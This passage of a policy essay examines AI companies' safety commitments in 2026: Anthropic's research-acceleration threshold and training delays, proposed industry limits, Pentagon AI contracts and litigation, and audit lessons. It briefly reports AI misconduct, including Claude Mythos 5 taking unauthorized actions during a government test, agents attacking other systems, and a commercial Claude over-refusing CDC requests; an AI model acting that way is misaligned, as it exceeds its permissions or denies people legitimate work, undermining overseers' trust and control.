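Removing the entry-level researcher test loosened the policy most, since a company could automate junior work long before its overall progress doubled. Under the old policy, a model that crossed this lower threshold required an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model with harmful goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. Version 3.0 recommended that the industry make a similar argument.

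The July version also clarified that Anthropic must compare progress with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it had seen without such help. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI restores the old rate, then AI has doubled progress compared with the first baseline but not the second, so Anthropic hasn't crossed the threshold. The company argued that steady progress might stay steady, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the threshold harder to reach.

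Whether AI progress has doubled in speed remains very hard to measure. In the policy's own example, a normal year brings a ninefold improvement in effective scale, which combines computing power with better algorithms, and a year at double speed brings an 81-fold improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, an outside evaluator, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in Anthropic's private August risk report. In the policy's example, that would be about a 76-fold improvement. No current method could reliably tell 76 from 81, yet Anthropic's duties depend on which side of the double-speed threshold progress falls.

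### What happened when Anthropic met it

Anthropic's August report put the speed-up below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July. When the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, it had not designated any model as exceeding the threshold. In an amended filing on November 2, it said it might "imminently" do so. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones.

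Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a forecast, because by the time benchmark results show an acceleration, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner notes that the filing specifies neither the future models nor how much acceleration Anthropic expects, and that METR could not publish the company's forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them. He also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who read only the policy page would not have learned that the company had reached its most serious threshold.

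Under version 2.2, dramatic acceleration called for at least ASL-4 security, designed to stop governments from stealing a model's weights. If Anthropic couldn't provide it, the policy implied a pause unless the company used its escape clause. The old threshold concerned what a model could do, while the November statement concerned where research was heading, so the comparison isn't exact. In the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was somewhat uncertain.

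Version 3.4 required much less. Anthropic had to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyze records of its critical AI development, test its models for harmful tendencies, get better at attacking its own safeguards, and submit reports on all this to outside review. It had launched the security projects by April, and in October it met its goal for testing its safeguards. Both came before it announced that it had reached the threshold, so reaching it added little. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

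It is also unclear whether the threshold triggered the promises to delay. Those apply once Anthropic has developed a highly capable model or is about to, and a forecast about "future models" doesn't specify how soon those models will arrive. Even if they are imminent, the promises apply only if Anthropic has clear evidence that its rivals are far behind, or strong evidence that all of them are careful. California can fine a developer for violating its own published framework, but Anthropic meets its legal duties with a separate document from the one that contains these promises.

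### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic and OpenAI have still stopped some work voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks amid concerns about AI agents attacking other systems, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team could return to its old job only after meeting set criteria.

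On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it would use the time to improve security and alignment and would wait longer if necessary. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, it promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve future models.

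How large these measures seem depends on the comparison. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. He expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout a period of rapid self-improvement.

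Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher, comparing the plan to slowing a car slightly near the edge of a canyon in fog. He assumed that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement took off. With a 14-day wait for each, the delay would total 12 weeks. That could still be useful if researchers know which safety problems to work on, but Lifland thinks they need many years.

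In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He also thinks a leading company can improve its rivals' behavior. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company has to join the race to lead it, which encourages everyone else to go faster. He also notes that Amodei admits a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one.

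Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an international agreement. If China refused, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Williams and Freund likewise thought a pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted collective action.

The disagreement depends heavily on how rivals and governments would respond. If nobody followed Anthropic's example, a long pause would mostly reduce its influence. If it led to regulation, that could do much more good than any safety research Anthropic did during the pause. The events of 2026 provide only slight evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic paused at around the same time and remained close rivals, but each was reacting to problems with its own models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports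 that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the November delay. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, but one day's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long pause.

### Attempts at joint limits

Companies that won't stop alone have begun to propose limits for everyone. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in June 2026 and four days later released a model that topped every major benchmark. The Internet Governance Project (2026) responded that ways to verify an agreement might help, but that the hard part was getting rivals to commit to one, especially if it meant sharing data or losing an advantage. By September, the leading companies had signed a joint letter about "pacing the frontier". In a November essay, Amodei went further and proposed legislation.

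His bill would let the government block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave up a similar rule in February. The collective-action argument supports applying the rule to every company at once, but the thresholds would be just as ambiguous for a regulator. Amodei's proposed waiting period avoids some of that difficulty. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly better model to improve future ones. An inspector would still have to decide which models were significantly better, but could then check dates and computer records.

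OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on November 30, the day Amodei's essay appeared. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to change those limits over time. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words (or parts of words), if pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then:

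perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Such a limit is attractive because it replaces a debate about what a model can do with one number.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives the company's own perplexity figures and offers to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Perplexity could indeed miss a lot, because a company could make a model much better at planning or hacking without making it better at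 predicting ordinary text. It might work as one of several measures, but a limit based on it alone would direct research toward capabilities it doesn't measure.

Any private agreement also carries legal risk. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The article also says that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Companies can probably share research on safeguards without much legal risk, but an agreement to hold back better products is much closer to what antitrust law forbids, even if its purpose is safety. Legislation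 would reduce that risk because companies would be following a public rule rather than a private deal.

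## Three military AI contracts compared

Nobody outside Anthropic could have stopped it from dropping its promise to pause. A contract gives a second party some power over a limit, but in 2026 that party was the Pentagon, which wanted the limits removed. It asked AI developers to let it use their models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each named mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons as uses to avoid, but they ended up with three different sets of terms.

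### Anthropic's refusal

The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government accepted those bans for two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

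That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two bans. So even the company that held out loosened its limits at a customer's request. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

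Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. More reliable models could remove that objection, so lifting the weapons ban could one day be a genuine revision rather than erosion. He objected to surveillance because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Better models make that problem worse, and a promise to obey the law doesn't solve it.

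Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

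Anthropic knew about the threats when it refused, so this is the clearest case so far of a company keeping a limit after it became expensive. The meeting with Hegseth took place on the day that Anthropic's new safety policy, without the promise to pause, took effect. The same leaders therefore gave up one limit and defended another in the same week. One likely reason is that the two bans were short, already in force and easy for outsiders to understand, whereas the pause depended on thresholds that Anthropic could no longer apply with confidence. Keeping the bans also put only part of its business at risk, while a long pause could have ended its place among the leading developers.

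### The Pentagon's argument

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide how the military fights, not "unelected tech executives". Voters can't replace Anthropic's leaders as they can a president. A supplier's restrictions could also be impractical in combat, because a commander under attack could hardly wait for a company's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans.

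Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. If so, Anthropic's bans on these two uses would have barely limited the military's ordinary use of AI. But people can disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, or how much human involvement a fast missile-defense system needs, and the Pentagon didn't want a supplier to settle such questions.

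Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility. She was not endorsing the Pentagon's position, since she objected to companies' influence over targeting as well as over safeguards.

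The argument from democracy is strong against a company that tries to direct military operations, but weaker against one that declines to sell a product for certain uses. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Elected government also includes Congress, which has seen little of what the Pentagon agreed to and can't oversee limits it isn't allowed to read. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In a July letter published by her office (2026), Senator Warren complained that the department had released "no meaningful information" about the contracts' safeguards.

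### Two designations, two rulings

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose its systems to sabotage or spying. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation on March 26 and ruled against it on August 27. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that the law was aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Her ruling also covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors.

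Much of the case depended on what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but had no evidence that the company planned to. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal, which Lin also found hard to reconcile with the designation.

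The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and Anthropic challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtained AI during a war. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

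Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the designation on September 25, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They rejected the claim of retaliation and considered the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

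The different laws don't fully explain the different results, because both courts considered whether the government had retaliated. Lin treated the officials' angry public statements and the thin record as signs that national security was a pretext. The Washington majority gave more weight to Hegseth's judgment about the risk. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

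Anthropic's lack of remote access doesn't fully address that concern, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, until Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. But the two bans were terms in a usage policy, which couldn't make Claude refuse anything. The Pentagon and its contractors also tested each version before using it. If they had found that Claude refused too often, they could have rejected it without calling Anthropic a security risk.

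On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic is shut out of military contracts, but Lin's ruling protects its business with other agencies and with contractors' civilian operations.

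Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. The company had reason to give the court a high figure, though the government offered no evidence against it. Lin's injunction stopped most of the measures within a month, but by then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

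### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The next day, it published excerpts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three red lines against using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", and its limits are narrower than the red lines.

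OpenAI's weapons clause bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If Pentagon policy required human control over one kind of weapon but not another, OpenAI's clause would apply only to the first, while Anthropic's ban would apply to both. The Pentagon also writes the policy. The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, because it covers only decisions that already require a person's approval.

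OpenAI says its limits would survive a change in the rules because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published text supports this most clearly for a January 2023 Pentagon directive, which it cites by date, but the sentence citing that directive is about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so the Pentagon could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time. The full contract may be clearer.

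Neither company's weapons limit deals with careless approval. A model that picks targets for an officer to approve isn't directing a weapon independently, even if the officer approves every target without looking. Officers have far more at stake than the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but they may have less time.

On surveillance, the original text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law. On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened this to say that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The new language also covers personal data that the government buys commercially, which an agency could have argued was no longer private because anyone could buy it. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National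 Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The word "intentionally" still leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental.

OpenAI said it amended the text to make its principles as clear as possible. It had published the first version two days earlier, so outsiders could see what was missing and criticize it, though this doesn't prove that criticism caused the change.

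OpenAI's other protections do not depend on the contract's wording. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI runs its own safety systems, including classifiers it can update. Its employees with security clearances work with the military and monitor how the safeguards perform. OpenAI says this setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody has crossed its red lines. It claims its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

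OpenAI is probably right that it can detect more. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov assigned risk scores to users' requests, but Anthropic couldn't see those either. Lin's ruling describes Anthropic's bans as a "purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means to enforce.

It is less clear how much OpenAI could learn from its own systems. A request to find links between phone records may not reveal whose records they are or how an agency obtained them. OpenAI's cleared employees could ask questions, but secrecy rules would probably prevent them from telling the public what they learned. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he runs a rival company and was not a neutral judge.

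### What the contract records add

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of Pentagon AI contracts, many of them heavily redacted, which The Intercept sued to obtain. They cover the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and some later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and all four agreements provided for the companies and the military to share information. A company that later objected to how the military used its model would therefore have been confronting a close partner.

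One document called for OpenAI to supply "mission models" for national security with "minimal refusal rates". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that it was not providing models with their "guardrails off". OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon removed it. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains those words.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and the government hadn't marked the document as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The government promised to provide the correct document but gave no date. In the February 27 contract for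 classified networks, the section with the same heading is completely redacted.

The records show that the Pentagon wanted the phrase, since OpenAI says the department proposed it, but they don't establish that OpenAI agreed to it. A model with a low refusal rate could also still have safeguards. OpenAI could train it to answer more military questions and use separate classifiers to block forbidden uses. The redactions hide whether it did so.

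### Google's weaker wording

Google's agreement came in April, a little over a year after the company deleted its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance. The known terms come from press reports. According to these reports, Google's AI "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, Google gets no veto over lawful military decisions, and it must adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

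"Should not" usually expresses an expectation, while "shall not" creates a duty. A court might still give Google's phrase some force, but a government lawyer could reasonably argue that ignoring it breaks no promise. The term on safety filters matters more in practice, because a filter offers little protection against a customer who can have it relaxed. OpenAI says it keeps full control over its safety systems, whereas Google has reportedly agreed to change its own at the Pentagon's request. The Pentagon could have good reasons to ask, such as when a filter designed for the public blocks an ordinary question about explosives.

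| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording** | Bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Allows all lawful purposes. Bans intentional domestic surveillance, and independent control of weapons where existing rules require a human | Allows any lawful purpose. AI "should not" be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons |
| **Who interprets it** | Anthropic claimed the right to grant exceptions, which the Pentagon rejected | Mostly the government, though OpenAI decides what its safety systems block | The government, since Google has no veto |
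| **Who can detect a breach** | The Pentagon and its contractors | OpenAI, in part, through classifiers and cleared staff | Unclear |
| **Remedy** | Stop supplying new models. Anthropic couldn't switch off those already delivered | End the contract | None reported |
| **Cost of refusal** | Exclusion from military contracts, and a threatened loss of billions | None, since it accepted "all lawful purposes" | None, since it accepted "any lawful purpose" |

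Anthropic's contract had the strongest wording, but the company couldn't see whether the Pentagon obeyed it, while OpenAI accepted weaker wording and could monitor compliance better. A contract combining Anthropic's bans with OpenAI's monitoring would have been stronger than either, but as far as the public record shows, no company has one.

### When a contract can hold a limit

These limits restrict the customer, so the customer is the one who might break them. A contract deters a breach if the customer expects to lose more than it would gain. Suppose the Pentagon would gain G from a forbidden use and lose L if the supplier ended the contract. The supplier notices the breach with probability d, and if it notices, it ends the contract with probability w. The threat works if:

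d × w × L > G

If the supplier notices half of all breaches and acts on one in five of those, the threat of termination deters the Pentagon only if it stands to lose more than ten times what it gains from a breach. If the supplier can't detect breaches at all, no threat of termination is large enough. Anthropic had almost no way to detect breaches of its bans under its old contract. The bans may still have influenced officials who wanted to keep their word, and a whistleblower or journalist could have exposed a breach, as The Guardian did before Microsoft cut off the Israeli intelligence unit. Such reports are less likely when the work takes place on classified networks.

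A supplier can also lose its customer's trust by looking for a breach. One of the Pentagon's complaints was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had "questioned" the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but the government still cited the episode as a reason for distrust. A supplier that can't see how its product is used has to ask someone, so a contract should give it an explicit right to ask.

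Anthropic has shown that it will risk its business to keep a limit, but nobody knows whether OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but that it didn't expect this to happen. Ending the contract wouldn't undo the breach, and OpenAI would no longer see what the military was doing. A right to suspend one user or one kind of use would give OpenAI a more believable threat, because it could act on it without ending the whole contract.

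The size of L depends on how easily the Pentagon can replace a supplier. In February Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors to choose from. By May he had agreements with eight. Each new supplier weakens any one supplier's threat to leave, unless the other suppliers insist on the same limits. Anthropic ended up like the firm in the two-firm game that keeps its limit while its rival loosens its own.

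Anthropic's refusal may still have helped its rivals negotiate. The Pentagon was about to lose one supplier when OpenAI signed, so it had reason to accept some written limits from another. OpenAI also asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company. Neither fact shows what the Pentagon would have accepted if Anthropic had given in.

The designation may have a more lasting effect on w, the willingness to enforce. A company that ends a contract normally loses only that contract's revenue. After the Washington ruling, a supplier must also consider whether the Pentagon will exclude it from all military work, including work it does through other contractors. If it withdraws during a conflict, it might look like the danger the majority described. Lin found that the government had tried to make a public example of Anthropic, and a public example works by deterring others. If the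 full appeals court leaves the September ruling in place, suppliers will have less reason to enforce the limits they negotiate.

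## Audit trials and compliance studies

Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed its two bans, and the public similarly struggles to see whether AI companies keep their promises about their own conduct. The usual remedy is an external audit, which compares what a company does with what it said it would do. Audits of AI companies are too recent to have much of a record, but older industries have a longer one, including a randomized trial of auditors in India.

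### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who honestly reported high pollution risked losing the client to a more lenient one. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that randomly assigned 473 plants to either the existing system or a reformed one.

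| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Who checked the auditor | Nobody, as a matter of routine | A second team, which repeated a sample of the measurements |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |

The researchers measured emissions themselves, so they could tell how inaccurate the audits were. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the real figure was 59%. A regulator relying on those audits would have identified at most one violator in eight. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

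In the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was compliant. Some auditors worked in both systems at once and told the truth more often in the reformed one, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution and had been responding to their incentives. Plants in the reformed system cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is small compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

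Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. The changes may reinforce each other. Suppose that an honest report costs an auditor one year's fee, because the plant hires someone else, and that a second team repeats one measurement in five. A penalty for lying would then have to exceed five years' fees to deter it. If a random draw assigns the auditor, an honest report costs nothing, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

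Honest audits reduced pollution only because Gujarat's regulator could punish polluters. It could order a plant to close, and it was most likely to act against extreme polluters, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants improved most. The state had also set the pollution limit, so a plant with a reading above it could not raise the limit and had to clean up or cheat.

### Responsible Care

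The American chemical industry's Responsible Care program was closer to the AI companies' approach. The industry's trade association created it after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution and safety, but the program had no explicit sanctions for those that didn't.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data that plants must report to the federal government. Firms with relatively high pollution were more likely to join. After joining, they improved more slowly than firms outside the program.

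The comparison with nonmembers matters because emissions were falling across the whole industry. A member could credit Responsible Care for its own improvement even if the program had contributed nothing. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's cleanup mainly to public pressure and gains in efficiency. When an AI company with a safety framework gets safer, it is similarly unclear whether the framework was the cause, and nobody has a good comparison group to find out.

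Firms chose whether to join, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Members may have faced technical obstacles that the researchers couldn't measure. King and Lenox thought it more likely that some firms joined for the reputation and did little of the work, since nothing happened to them if they fell short. The racing theory would predict this free-riding.

The industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added third-party verification to its security program. From 2005 every member needed outside certification. If the program's main weakness had been the lack of outside checks, members should then have begun to outperform other firms.

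Outside certification doesn't seem to have reduced emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions, using a method meant to separate the program's effect from the kind of firm that joins it. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But two disappointing results on different outcomes are a reason for caution about relying on outside certification to make self-regulation work.

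Certifiers in Responsible Care checked whether a company had a proper management system, with procedures, records and people in charge. A company can have all of these and still pollute. The companies also hired their own certifiers, as plants did in Gujarat's unreformed system. I expect this kind of check to improve paperwork more than conduct.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that more successful programs use pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, often have third parties check compliance, and give members a forum for changing the rules. He also cites a federal report that credits his work with Lenox for helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The studies of certification suggest that this assessment is too favorable.

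### Scores for AI companies

Early Responsible Care relied on its members' own reports, and outside scores of AI companies also rely mostly on what the companies report. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gave OpenAI the highest score, 83%, against an average of 53%, but it could credit companies only for what they had disclosed.

The White House commitments were also hard to score because their scope was loose. The first seven companies signed in July 2023, and their promises covered models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. A company slightly behind the leader could argue that it had no such model and so had no obligations. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House instead defined the scope by each company's own most advanced model.

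Stelling and colleagues graded the commitments in the safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit, and Zhu tracked how the frameworks' wording changed, but neither checked whether the companies did what the frameworks required. Compliance has to be assessed separately from content because a company can comply fully with a framework that requires very little. Checking whether a company follows a demanding framework usually requires access to its internal records.

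### METR's access to Anthropic

METR has come closest to doing this. It has reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk several times since October 2025. That month, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's report. The terms of its reviews have varied a good deal since then.

| Work | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
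|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days of testing | Could review and edit the summary |
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact anything not already public |
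| Terms announced in October 2026 | Access like that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto, and redactions only in set categories |

METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its September summary that Anthropic had been able to edit the text and that METR had approved the final version. Anthropic had the right to suppress the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. A veto can still influence a reviewer even if it is never used, because the reviewer knows which conclusions might lead the company to use it.

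METR has criticized Anthropic anyway. In its review of the company's February 2026 report, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge such things. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

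The November work went much deeper. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full time at Anthropic from mid-August to late October, and its staff held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark results for unreleased models and data on computing power, headcount and internal AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it depended on the company's records of what they could do.

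### What METR corrected and what Anthropic withheld

METR had access to the private version of Anthropic's August report and compared it with the public one. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling of progress was part of the company's threshold. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

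The public sentence was arguably true, and an auditor who checked only for false statements might have passed it, but it left out the doubt readers would most have wanted to know about. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use by mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, so its disagreement was about the threshold, not the immediate danger.

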